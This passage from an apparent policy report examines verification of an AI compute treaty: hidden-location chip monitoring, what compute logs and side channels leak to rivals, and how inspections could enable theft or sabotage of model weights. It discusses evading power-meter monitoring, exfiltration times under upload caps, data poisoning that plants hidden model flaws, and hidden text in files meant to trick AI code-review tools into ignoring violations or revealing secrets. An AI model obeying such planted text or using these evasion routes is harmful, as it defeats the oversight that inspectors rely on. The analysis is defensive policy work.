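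The simplest concession is to exempt military chips, but a state could then move forbidden training onto them. Limiting the number of exempt chips would reduce the problem. If a forbidden training run needed 50 million chip-hours, it would take about seven months on 10,000 exempt chips running continuously, and almost three years on 2,000. These times would shrink as training became more efficient, which Harack and colleagues assume may happen rapidly. The parties would therefore have to lower the limit regularly, and an army would probably resist giving up chips it already used.

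A more ambitious remedy is to monitor the chips without revealing where they are. Inspectors from both sides could examine each chip and a monitoring device at a neutral place, seal them together in a tamper-evident case, and give the device a secret cryptographic key. The owner would then take the sealed unit to an undisclosed site. The device would sign reports on the chip's activity with the key so that nobody could forge them, and the owner would send them through a relay that concealed their origin. Inspectors would periodically choose units at random for the owner to bring back for examination.

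A treaty that tracked sealed units instead of addresses would let owners move their machines in wartime without breaking it. Yandex moved its supercomputers within about 18 days of the first strike, and Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *"Яндекс" разместил три своих суперкомпьютера на новых площадках* (2026) reports that the company planned to spread them over different sites. Under a treaty based on addresses, an owner in that position would have to tell its rivals where the machines had gone or break the agreement.

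The random checks could catch widespread tampering. If an owner had tampered with 5% of 1,000 sealed units, a random sample of 50 would have a more than 90% chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors would catch the tampering only if they could recognize it and the owner could not repair the unit before handing it over. Without surprise visits, the owner has plenty of time alone with the hardware.

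The reports could also reveal the location. A signal travels through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, so a device that replies within 5 milliseconds can be no more than 500 km away. The owner can prevent this by sending the reports in batches, perhaps once a day, but the inspecting party would then learn of violations later. It would also no longer be able to use fast replies to prove that a chip is still in the region where it is supposed to be. The owner would also need to be sure that the other side had not hidden a radio beacon in the device, and that nobody was following the trucks carrying units to and from the neutral site.

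Even a perfect device would not hide a large cluster. If each chip, with its share of the server, draws 1.5 kilowatts, and cooling and other overhead add 30%, a thousand chips would draw about 2 megawatts. A large military base could plausibly conceal a cluster of that size among its other buildings. A hundred thousand chips would draw about 200 megawatts, and their cooling equipment would be visible from space unless the owner went to great lengths to hide it.

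Hidden-location monitoring therefore makes sense mainly for small military clusters, and only alongside some way of tracking chip production and sales. The sealed devices can verify that registered chips are used within the rules, but they cannot detect chips the owner never registered. There is also no monitoring hardware yet that both sides could trust. For now, an army that refuses to disclose its locations would probably need an exemption with a numerical limit.

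### Building AI sites away from military ones

States could also make declarations less dangerous by keeping AI data centers away from sensitive sites, as Harack and colleagues advise. This limits what inspectors can see and also keeps a declared address from revealing a secret base nearby.

Distance does much less to prevent attacks on the AI site itself. Iran's stated objection to the Bahrain data center was to its work for the US military and intelligence services, not to what stood near it, and those customers could have used its computers from anywhere. To remove that motive, a company would have to move military work onto separate machines at separate sites and convince its enemies that it had done so. Convincing them would be hard because outsiders cannot see what the chips are doing, and proving it would require the kind of disclosure that the separation was meant to avoid.

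Remote sites are harder for drones to reach. In November, President Putin ordered a program to build data centers in Russia's coal regions, beginning with Kuzbass and Yakutia, thousands of kilometers from Ukraine. CNews' *Путин поручил строить «дата-центры судного дня» в угледобывающих регионах России* (2026) calls them "doomsday data centers." A big new building in an empty region is easy to spot from space, which helps verification. The owner also gives up less security by declaring the address, because it relies on distance for protection. But few places this isolated have enough power, network connections and staff, and distance protects less against long-range missiles.

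Military and civilian computing are easiest to separate before construction, when a treaty or a government can still influence where a site goes. If a data center already serves both military and civilian customers, moving the military work would usually be cheaper than moving the building. The military would then have its own, smaller cluster and would want to keep it off the list of disclosed sites.

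## What can a rival learn from compute records?

A party needs compute records as well as a site list to show that it has delayed a training run or kept one below a limit. These records can range from one total per quarter to a log of every job on every chip. A quarterly total gives a rival little information that it could not estimate from outside. But a rival can use a detailed log to work out when the next model is coming, how efficient the developer's software is and how the developer divides a model among its chips.

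### What goes into a record

Inspectors could have a good reason to ask for any of the fields below, but each also gives away collateral information.

| Field | Compliance question | What else a rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and types | Is the party under a cap on chips? | Total capacity, dependence on particular suppliers |
| Hours used | Do the chip-hours add up? | Reserve capacity |
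| Job start and end times | Did a promised pause happen? | Training schedule, likely release dates |
| Utilization | How much computation did the chips do in those hours? | Efficiency of the developer's software |
| Failures | Did missing chips break, or did the owner move them? | Reliability, weak components, speed of repair |
| Network traffic | Did separate groups of chips work on one run? | Bottlenecks, the way the developer splits up a model |
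| Power draw | Is the declared activity physically plausible? | Type of work, daily pattern of customer demand |
| Workload code | Was the work what the owner said it was? | Training methods, research plans, purpose of military work |

A rival could use hardware failure logs to work out which components wear out and how quickly the owner replaces them. If the owner's country cannot easily buy more chips, the rival could also estimate how long the existing computing capacity will last. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) note in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, that a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes. That adds up to more than 4,000 failures in 90 days. Inspectors would need the details only if chips went missing and the owner said they had broken.

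Records can expose customers and military users without naming them. If jobs on one block of chips are never interrupted to make room for other work, or if the number of jobs rises sharply during a military exercise, the user is probably not an ordinary company.

### A training run in four numbers

Erben and colleagues calculate the computation in a training run by multiplying four figures:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilization

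Peak speed is a chip's theoretical maximum. For Nvidia's H100 it is close to 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit number format that is standard for training. Utilization is the share of that maximum the chips actually reach, typically 20% to 60% for language models. Suppose 100,000 such chips train a model for 90 days at 40%. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the total is:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × (90 × 86,400) × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

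If a treaty capped training runs at 5 × 10²⁶ operations, these four figures, if true, would show that the run was legal. None of them describes the model. A rival can look up the peak speed and may be able to estimate the number of chips from satellite images. Utilization is harder to guess, though Erben and colleagues consider it less sensitive than a model's design or training data. A rival that reached only 30% on the same hardware would need 120 days for the same run. It would learn from the record that better software could save a month, but not how to write that software.

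These figures cover only the run the owner declared. In the other 275 days of the year, the same cluster could perform another 9.5 × 10²⁶ operations at the same utilization, enough for three more runs of that size. The owner therefore also has to account for the remaining 660 million chip-hours. It can do this with a few more totals, such as the hours the chips spent serving customers, running small experiments and standing idle, but the idle hours would show a rival how much reserve capacity the owner has.

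The inspecting party might also want the start and end times of individual jobs. The log might then show a batch of short jobs before the 90-day run and a series of medium-sized ones after it. The short jobs are probably tests. Erben and colleagues describe a timeline in which developers run the experiments that settle a model's design two to six weeks before training begins. A rival that saw the next batch of tests would therefore know weeks ahead that a big run was coming. It could hurry its own release, or time an act of sabotage for when an interruption would do the most damage. The later jobs are probably refinements, and a rival that knows how long they took for one model can estimate when the next will be ready.

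A rival can learn even more from network records. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied a working platform that rents out chips for training. Customers kept the setup of their jobs private from the platform's operators, but the network switches recorded which chip sent data to which, when, and how much. Chips working on the same job exchange data only with each other, so the researchers could group the chips by job. From one minute of these records, they correctly identified 19 training jobs on a cluster of 2,880 GPUs.

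The researchers then looked at five jobs that used 1,024 GPUs each. Developers spread a training run over many chips by giving copies of the model different data, placing successive parts of the model on different chips, or both. Again using one minute of records, the researchers correctly identified the purpose of each connection. On a job of the same size, they reconstructed the timing of the training steps to within 0.3%, and elsewhere in the cluster they could see which switches had slowed down. This is strong evidence that records can reveal trade secrets even without containing a model's data or code. The conditions were favorable, though, because the customers were not disguising their traffic and the researchers knew which chips sat in which server.

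A rival can combine such timings with the total to learn about the model. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token (a short piece of text) and D is the number of tokens it trains on. If the total is 3.1 × 10²⁶, then N × D is about 5.2 × 10²⁵. If a leak revealed that N was a trillion, the rival could calculate that D was about 52 trillion. If the network records showed a training step every 10 seconds, it could also calculate that each step used about 67 million tokens. The rival could therefore learn figures that the developer never disclosed and may treat as proprietary.

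### What power and timing measurements show

Computers give off physical signals as they work, such as changes in power draw, timing and radio emissions, known as side channels. Experiments on real clusters and data-center chips show that these signals can reveal what kind of work a chip is doing. The experiments that recovered a model's weights used much smaller devices.

In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) tried to identify types of neural network from 60 seconds of data on each GPU's utilization, memory, temperature and power, recorded on a working research cluster. Their best program distinguished 26 types with 93% accuracy. It was less accurate on the first minute of a job, perhaps because many programs start by loading data. The networks were well known and the program was trained on labeled examples of each, so a rival could not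 identify a secret design this way. It might, however, recognize that a developer had switched to a published design.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) distinguished training from other work with about 98% accuracy by reading nine of the chips' built-in counters once a second on servers with one to eight GPUs. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200, a data-center GPU, and used five seconds of measurements to separate training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Training stands out because the chip regularly pauses its heavy calculation to update the weights. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes timing and memory measurements that track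 how busy a GPU is even when nobody trusts its built-in counters.

Inspectors would want most of what a rival could learn from compute records, since it helps them check a declaration. Recovering the model itself is much harder. Xiao, Feng and colleagues picked up radio emissions from five consumer GPUs at distances of up to 6 meters and reconstructed the layout of the networks running on them. They identified the boundaries between layers with 97.6% accuracy and the layers' settings with 94.0%, but did not recover the weights. In *Kraken* (2026), Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues extracted weights from a two-layer network on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for devices such as robots, by holding a probe right next to the chip. They also found signs of leakage from a language model on a gaming card 100 cm away, behind glass, but they call this result exploratory.

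These attacks are far from being able to steal a frontier model. In *Beyond TVLA*, Mikulec, Breier and Hou (2026) needed 50,000 power measurements of one artificial neuron on a microcontroller to recover one byte of one weight. The device was shuffling its calculations as a defense, which made the recovery harder. A large cluster would be harder to measure than a microcontroller because it performs vast numbers of calculations at once, and each adds noise to the measurement of the others.

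Ordinary compute records are also far too coarse for such attacks. Horvath and colleagues took 20 billion samples a second, while the counters that Rahman and Tajdari used give one reading a second. Later AI systems could not recover weights that the readings never captured. A sensor beside the chips is riskier, because it could sample faster than inspectors need. Limiting its sampling rate should help. Gargiulo and Kulp sampled 10 million times a second, but their classifier did almost as well when they kept only one sample in 256, or about 39,000 a second. The chip that Horvath and colleagues attacked went through more than 20,000 clock cycles between two such samples.

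### Records that reveal more together

A quarterly total of compute use fits many training schedules, but weekly totals for the same quarter would show roughly when a large run began, whether it stalled and when it ended. After a year or two of weekly totals, a rival could see how often the developer trains a new model and predict when it will train the next one. Daley makes this point about reports that contain only totals, and adds that patterns of outages may reveal how reliable a country's computing base is.

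Totals can also reveal a number that the owner meant to withhold. Suppose inspectors are allowed to ask for the total chip-hours used at any group of sites. The owner reports that all sites together used 500 million in a 30-day month, and that all sites except one used 470 million. The excluded site therefore used 30 million, equivalent to about 42,000 chips running around the clock. If that site does military work, the owner has disclosed the scale of that work by answering two questions that each looked harmless.

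A rival can learn more by combining the records with public information. Satellite images of cooling equipment suggest how much computing a site could do, and comparing that with the hours in the record shows how much capacity it has in reserve. Job advertisements for biologists or chip designers, posted shortly before a new series of computing tasks appears in the record, hint at what the computing is for. A research paper that mentions a model's size supplies the N in the calculation above. Each inference may be weak, but an intelligence service can check them against each other.

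Site-level power data is probably less revealing. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) shows that language-model servers switch between high-power, low-power and idle states as requests arrive, and that adding up these states gives a realistic power profile of a whole facility. A rival would have to work backwards from the total to individual servers, but many combinations of jobs produce the same total. The rival might still see when customers are most active, or notice a surge during a crisis.

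Stored records become more useful as methods of analysis improve. Researchers are already collecting training data for such methods. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) records the power draw of four-GPU runs about ten times a second, along with the model's size, the length of the texts and other settings. An analyst could train software on this data and apply it to power records from years earlier. An inspection could supply even better training data. Scher and Thiergart suggest that temporary access to an owner's code would make it easier to classify work from power measurements, because inspectors would have correctly labeled samples. A rival that kept those samples could use them to interpret the other records it had stored.

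How much a disclosure matters depends on how long the information stays useful to a rival. A training schedule is of little use after the developer releases the model. The failure rate of chips that will stay in service for five years, or the usual workload of a military site, remains useful for much longer. Owners should therefore be more careful with information that stays useful for longer, even if it seems less sensitive when they share it.

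### What the simple remedies cost

The most obvious protection is to share coarser totals. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept average utilization and total running time instead of logs for every chip, partly because the full logs would be unwieldy. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that EU guidelines allow estimates of training computation to have a 30% error margin. For the run above, that margin stretches from about 2.2 × 10²⁶ to 4.0 × 10²⁶ operations, which is precise enough to check a cap of 5 × 10²⁶ but not one of 3.5 × 10²⁶. Parties that want to exchange rough figures therefore need to stay well below the limit.

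A rough total is also easier to fake. Erben and colleagues propose comparing it with a second estimate based on the model's size and training data, since the two methods normally agree within a factor of two. They acknowledge that this would not catch a developer who falsified both. The comparison also requires the developer to disclose details about the model and its data that the hardware total was supposed to keep private.

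A power meter seems like a better check because the owner can't easily falsify how much electricity a building draws, but it can still miss hidden work. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured how much hidden work such a meter could miss on A100 chips. The energy an operation needs depends on the number format, the data, and the chip's voltage. A cheater can therefore run the declared work in a way that uses less energy than inspectors assume, and use the difference for hidden work.

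The hidden work is measured as a share of what the chips could do at full speed in the declared number format. In the worst case, inspectors using the meter could not rule out hidden work of 116%, a figure that can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster format. That is a cautious upper limit, but one tested schedule would have hidden at least 41%. When inspectors could also observe the chips' operating settings and re-run the declared work, among other concessions, the upper limit fell to 5.9%.

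These results quantify the tradeoff between transparency and security. The cluster in the example could perform 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at full speed. If the same percentages applied to it, which nobody has tested, a cheater could hide a second run as large as the declared one from inspectors who had only a power meter. With the extra access, the cheater could hide at most about a seventh as much, but the owner would have to let inspectors re-run its real workload.

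Delaying the release of records protects training schedules well, but it also delays warning of a forbidden run. If the owner reports each week with a two-week delay, inspectors learn of such a run within about three weeks, when a 90-day run is less than a quarter complete. If the owner reports each quarter with a three-month delay, inspectors may learn of the run only after it is over. Long delays can still work for proving a claim about the past, such as that a promised six-week pause took place, but they don't help a rival that is deciding this month whether to pause as well. Handing over a cryptographic commitment immediately would stop the owner from rewriting the record during the delay, but inspectors would not get the warning any sooner.

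If the treaty's rule is simple, inspectors lose little when fields are left out of the record. To check a cap on all computation, whatever its purpose, they don't need job times, network traffic or code. To check a limit on training alone, they need something that separates training from inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that this distinction may stop being useful, since developers increasingly improve results by using more computation when a model answers, and monitoring tools may become unable to tell the two kinds of work apart. The total computation used for training would then be a weaker guide to what a developer can do. For rules about particular models or research, Baker and colleagues argue that inspectors need to identify the models, data and code the owner used, so a record without those details is not enough.

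The parties could prevent the subtraction trick with the military site by agreeing on a short list of questions in advance and always asking them about the same group of sites. Inspectors would then find it harder to follow up on something odd, and a cheater would know exactly which numbers had to look right. Allowing a few extra questions each year would give inspectors back some flexibility, as long as someone checked what each new answer would reveal when combined with the old ones. Daley wants experts to test monitoring systems for this kind of leak.

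Limits on how long records are kept reduce what a later AI system or a thief who breaks into the inspectorate could learn from them. But the inspected party can't be sure that a rival has deleted every copy, so these limits work best when the rival never receives the raw records. Deletion also destroys evidence. If inspectors erased the logs after one year and a whistleblower reported a forbidden run two years after it ended, inspectors would have little to compare with the accusation. The owner could instead keep the originals and give inspectors only a cryptographic commitment to their contents. The treaty would then have to count a lost file as a violation, because otherwise a cheater could destroy incriminating files and claim to have lost them.

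## Could an inspection lead to sabotage or theft of model weights?

An inspection could lead to theft or sabotage, and the risk depends mostly on what the visitors can reach. Counting chips under escort adds little to the risk of losing the model weights, but an account on the developer's systems or a foreign device on its internal network could add a great deal. A rival may want to send inspectors as well as see compute records, because the records can be false and inspectors can compare them with the machines. The owner can remove sensitive fields from a record, but it has less control over what an inspector notices in a server room or what a monitoring device does after the inspector leaves.

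### How secure are AI data centers now?

An inspection adds less danger if a rival can already get in without one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, provides the usual scale for measuring security, with five levels defined by the attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures that would affect visitors |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Logs of access to sensitive assets |
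| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Restricted and logged visits |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Routine searches of the premises for unauthorized devices |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | No personal devices near the weights, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision for everyone, weights on an isolated network |

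Each security level takes much more effort than the one below it. RAND's benchmark calls for two independent layers of defense at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 could not yet be achieved. The more than 30 experts it interviewed, from government, the security industry and AI companies, largely agreed about the two lowest levels but not about the highest. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a leading state that had made the theft a top priority.

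Two later think tank studies found that the industry was not preparing for such attackers. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* draws on interviews and other input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. It concludes that new AI data centers are not on track to resist advanced states, and that no security standard exists specifically for them. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares the most common security standards with the way training clusters work. The standards mostly assume that defenders can inspect traffic as it enters or leaves a site, but most traffic in a training cluster runs between the chips, in volumes that ordinary monitoring tools may not be able to handle. The standards also do too little to protect checkpoints, the copies of a partly trained model that developers save in case a run crashes. Both studies rely on expert judgment and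 documents, so they are better evidence of where defenses are weak than of how often attackers get through.

SL5 looks more achievable than it did in 2024, at least for some sites. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that builders could make an SL5 facility today with proven technology, but only for running finished models, with fixed software and few connections. Training and research are harder to secure because researchers keep changing the code. After workshops with security engineers from AI developers, data-center companies and government, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first draft of a standard that also covers training and research. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

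*Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that the leading developers are currently at about SL3, which implies that criminals would probably fail to steal the weights but a capable state might succeed. Outsiders can only estimate this because developers keep the details of their defenses secret. An earlier review, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, found that only Anthropic said it wanted to protect its models against states, and doubted that Anthropic was on track to do so in time.

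Developers have also been hiring people with intelligence experience. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces." OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff to watch for threats from its own employees, and it warns in its stock-market filing of applicants who use false identities. These hires probably improve security, but they could also make a deal with China harder, because Chinese officials might reasonably wonder whether a company with former CIA officers on its security staff would pass on what it learned about visiting Chinese inspectors.

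The added risk of an inspection looks small when a site's security is already weak. Suppose a rival has a 40% chance of stealing the weights from a poorly protected site in a given year, and an inspection raises this to 43%. The owner may think the difference hardly matters. At a well-protected site, the same three-point increase, from 2% to 5%, would more than double the risk. Developers may therefore become more reluctant to admit inspectors as their security improves, unless the same improvements also limit what inspectors can do.

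### People who come inside

A large data center already admits many people who could do harm, including technicians, guards and suppliers' engineers. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, and several rely on people rather than software. Attackers can bribe or blackmail an employee, get their own candidate hired, or use access that the organization has approved, which inspectors would have. RAND's experts disagreed about many threats but generally agreed that insiders are a significant one.

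In a criminal case now before a court in San Francisco, prosecutors have charged an alleged insider, OpenAI engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found an audio recorder on September 30, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier. Security cameras had shown Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to enter it.

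Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his trial begins in January (凤凰网, *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审*, 2026). On November 24 a judge granted him bail, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government (The Jerusalem Post, *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). His lawyer says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets, while prosecutors deny that their investigation is complete (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bugging Case*, 2026). Prosecutors have since asked for him to be sent back to jail (Focal News, *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ*, 2026).

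Someone planted a recorder in an executive conference room at OpenAI, and it stayed there for about two days before anyone noticed. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) quotes researchers who concluded that AI companies need tighter controls on what their employees can access. An inspector could leave a similar device behind. But inspectors counting chips have no reason to enter an executive conference room, so the owner can keep them out without weakening the inspection.

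Inspectors differ from employees mainly in who chooses them. If a site has 2,000 workers, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of secretly working for a rival state, the chance that at least one of them does is about 18%. If the rival then sends ten inspectors, each with a 1 in 10 chance of also working for its intelligence service, the chance of at least one spy among them is about 65%. These numbers are invented to illustrate why an owner might worry more about ten visitors than about its whole workforce.

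A spy among the inspectors would usually have fewer opportunities than a spy on the staff. A technician may work beside the servers for years and learn their weak points, while an inspector might spend three days there with an escort and no password. But arms treaties often give inspectors legal immunity, so an inspector may risk only expulsion where an employee would risk prison. Interviews with staff could also help a rival learn who has access to the weights and who is unhappy at work.

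The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised would be more like employees. A developer can vet them itself and take them to court if they steal something. It could hardly give the same access to someone a rival government had picked.

### Equipment that comes in or stays behind

A monitoring device can stay at a site much longer than an inspector. The inspecting party will want to design the device, or at least take it apart, because otherwise the owner could rig its readings. The owner will also want to take it apart, to check that it only takes measurements.

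Data center owners already risk sabotage or theft through their suppliers. IAPS warns that attackers could tamper with cables, cooling or power systems before installation, and that AI data centers depend on some components made in China. FAI adds that few companies make the key AI hardware, so buyers have little leverage to demand better security. If an American developer already runs its cluster on Chinese power equipment, a Chinese power meter on the same cable may not add much risk.

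However, an inspecting party would know exactly which cluster its meter was going to and could design the tampering for that cluster, whereas a supplier may not know which building its part will end up in. A supplier caught tampering could also lose its other customers, which might matter less to an inspecting party.

The device's location matters more than its type. A meter on the main power cable, outside the computing hall, can measure the site's total consumption and little else. A sensor next to the chips could also pick up side-channel signals, such as radio emissions. A network tap behind the gateway could copy readable traffic. If the traffic had to pass through the tap, a hostile designer could also use it to block or alter messages.

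Guards can't tell whether a device is safe by looking at it. RAND notes that anyone can buy a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer. An inspector's charging cable would therefore deserve as much attention as the official monitoring equipment. The AI chips also offer limited protection against someone who can touch them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can keep data encrypted while other parts of the computer handle it, but Thiergart and colleagues point out that makers of such commercial chips don't aim to protect them against physical attacks.

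### Connections and accounts

Continuous monitoring needs a way to get readings out of the building. If the device sends them over a network, the owner has to open a new connection, and attackers can try to use it to get into the facility's systems or to send data out.

Under the draft SL5 standard, the network that holds the most valuable models would have no outside connections. A live feed to a foreign inspectorate would break this rule. An owner could make the feed safer with a data diode, hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. RAND's design for secure inference sites uses such diodes. A diode that only let data out would stop hackers from entering through the feed, but it would not stop someone already inside from sending weights out with the readings.

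The draft standard is easier to reconcile with inspectors' visits than with live monitoring, because it already allows for outsiders who have to enter. Anyone without the highest clearance, including a supplier's engineer, needs a constant escort, and at least two cleared people must be present. Inspectors could enter under the same rules. Better security would therefore make occasional visits safer but live monitoring harder to accept.

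Temperature and power readings often come from the management network, which operators also use to restart machines and update their built-in software. FAI warns that an intruder on this network could do damage across a whole cluster. Even a read-only account for an inspector would give attackers a starting point. The owner could instead copy the readings to a separate machine and let inspectors log in there, but the inspectors would then have to trust that the copy was accurate.

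Giving outsiders access has already led to a breach at an AI developer. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorized group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access given to an outside contractor, on the day the model's limited release began. No inspectors were involved, and using a model is much less serious than copying its weights. But the breach shows that people other than the account holder can misuse an account. An inspectorate with accounts at several developers would be an attractive target for criminals and other states, even if all its inspectors were honest.

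AI tools that screen a developer's code and experiment logs for forbidden research would raise a similar problem. They would need access to nearly everything. An attacker could also hide text in the files to trick the tool into ignoring a violation or revealing secrets. Thiergart and colleagues list attacks on AI code reviewers among the dangers they want to prevent, and say that reliably detecting malicious inputs remains an open research problem.

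### How long would it take to steal a model?

Model weights are harder to smuggle out than most secrets because the files are so large. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Over a connection that carries 1 megabit (a million bits) a second, sending it would take:

2 × 10¹² × 8 / 10⁶ = 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 185 days

| Way out | Time for 2 terabytes |
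|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte a day | 2,000 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours |
| Portable drive, copying at 1 gigabyte a second | 33 minutes, plus the walk to the exit |

An owner can make model weights harder to steal by capping the amount of data that leaves the site. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposed such a cap because it would work even if attackers had taken over every server behind it. Karvonen (2024) calculated in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* that stealing GPT-4 would take more than five years if the hardware allowed only 1 gigabyte out each day. By then, the model would be long out of date. Karvonen noted, however, that thieves could shorten the time by compressing the weights. For example, storing each parameter in half a byte would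 halve the time and might make the model slightly worse.

A cap on outgoing data has to leave room for customer traffic. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, by Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, estimates that OpenAI sends out about 1 terabyte of text a day, about the size of a frontier model. A cap high enough for customers would therefore delay a thief by only about a day. A commenter on the post replied that somebody would surely notice if every customer request failed for 24 hours. A thief who wanted to stay hidden could use only the gap between normal traffic and the cap. If normal traffic were 1 terabyte a day and the cap were 1.1 terabytes, the gap would be 100 gigabytes a day, and stealing a 2-terabyte model would take 20 days.

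Compression can help the owner more than the thief. According to *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), ordinary text usually shrinks much more than weights do, so an owner that compresses its answers to customers can set a lower cap on outgoing data. Anthropic already limits outgoing data in some form, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits in 2024. Some thought them extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate users. The objection about users is weaker at a site that only trains models, because it serves no customers.

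A cap also has to cover the inspectors' own monitoring feed. If a device reported nine readings a second for each of 100,000 chips, at 4 bytes per reading, the feed would carry 3.6 megabytes a second. An attacker who filled it with weights instead could send out the 2-terabyte model in less than a week. A summary of 1 megabyte a day would need about 5,500 years to carry the same amount. Inspecting parties that want live monitoring should therefore let the equipment analyze the readings on site and send out only short results.

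A cap on network traffic wouldn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a portable drive, though, and a pocket-sized drive can hold 2 terabytes. Karvonen's estimate assumes perfect physical security. Guards would need to search visitors for recorders and tampered cables on the way in, and for drives on the way out. They would also have to search employees, who could carry the same drive and have more time to fill it. Any monitoring device with its own memory could also store weights, so the facility's owner would have a reason to keep or wipe it when the inspectors leave.

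Searches could be especially difficult at an SL5 site. Under the draft standard, transfers too large for the network cap would travel between sites on encrypted drives, so guards could not treat every drive as a sign of theft and would need to know which ones were supposed to leave.

An inspector walking past racks of chips would find it hard to get a readable copy of the weights onto a drive without stolen credentials or help from an employee. The storage systems that hold checkpoints are a greater risk, since a checkpoint is a complete copy of the model in a convenient form. Inspectors can count chips without going near those systems. They would have a stronger reason to ask for access if the agreement limited what a particular model could do, because they might then need to test the model itself.

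### Secrets that fit in someone's head

An inspector can't memorize 2 terabytes of weights, but can easily remember an idea for training a model more efficiently, and can leave with it without using a network or carrying anything a search could find. A 2,000-character page describing such an idea is about a billionth the size of the weights and could be sent over a 1-megabit-per-second connection in 16 milliseconds.

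RAND focused on weights partly because they are easier to defend than a model's architecture, the plan of its parts and how they connect. The architecture is much smaller than the weights, and many researchers and engineers have to know it. IAPS also considers weights unusually easy to defend compared with algorithms and ideas.

A stolen research idea may be worth more than stolen model weights. If a rival with 50,000 chips learned a method that halved the computation needed for training, it could train as if it had 100,000. That advantage might last for several generations of models, whereas stolen weights lose much of their value when a better model comes out. However, a thief can use stolen weights at once, without a large training cluster. Thiergart and colleagues expect internal research to make up more of a developer's value as AI does more of it, and they want to protect research and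 software along with the weights.

How much an inspector might learn about a developer's ideas depends on which promise they are checking. An inspector can check a cap on chips without seeing any code. But checking Anthropic's 14-day promise might require inspectors to read experiment logs and ask researchers what they were trying to do, and a rival developer would want that same information.

The owner could ask for inspectors who know little about training methods, but those inspectors might not recognize forbidden research. Secrecy agreements would also be hard to enforce. If a rival began using a similar method a year later, its researchers could say, perhaps truthfully, that they had thought of it themselves. Developers already face this risk when employees leave for competitors. Inspections would also give a foreign government a direct route to the information, which its own developers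 may have had no other way of getting.

### Sabotage

Sabotage is meant to make the owner's model or machines fail, rather than to obtain a working copy of the model. RAND deliberately left sabotage out of its 2024 study, so a site that met one of the study's security levels would not necessarily be safe from sabotage. The IAPS and FAI studies treat sabotage as a serious threat, and the draft SL5 standard is meant to protect models from tampering and disruption as well as theft.

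Sabotage can be harder to notice than theft because it does not require moving terabytes of data. A small change may be enough, and it may do nothing until long after the saboteur has left. A careful thief might also go undetected, since copying leaves the original intact, but defenders can look for the copying itself. Intruders can stay hidden for a long time. IAPS notes that Chinese state hackers have remained in critical American networks for months or even years.

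The easiest form of sabotage during a visit would be tampering with hardware, because visitors could have a chance to touch the machines. Ordinary failures could hide the damage, since a cluster of 100,000 chips already has about 48 hardware failures a day. Tampering that raised the rate by 5% would add two or three failures a day. Even if failures were otherwise random with a constant average rate, the increase would take about a month to stand out from chance variation. Tampering that made chips produce wrong results without breaking down could take even longer to trace.

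Inspections add much less to the risk from poisoned training data, meaning data that an attacker has altered to give the model a hidden flaw. Developers collect much of their data from public sources, so a rival can plant material there without needing an inspection. The flaw might appear only in response to certain inputs, long after training. Thiergart and colleagues would hold all outside data in a separate area until it had passed automated screening, but they concede that the best available screening would not stop a sophisticated attacker. The same caution would apply to any test data or software that inspectors brought.

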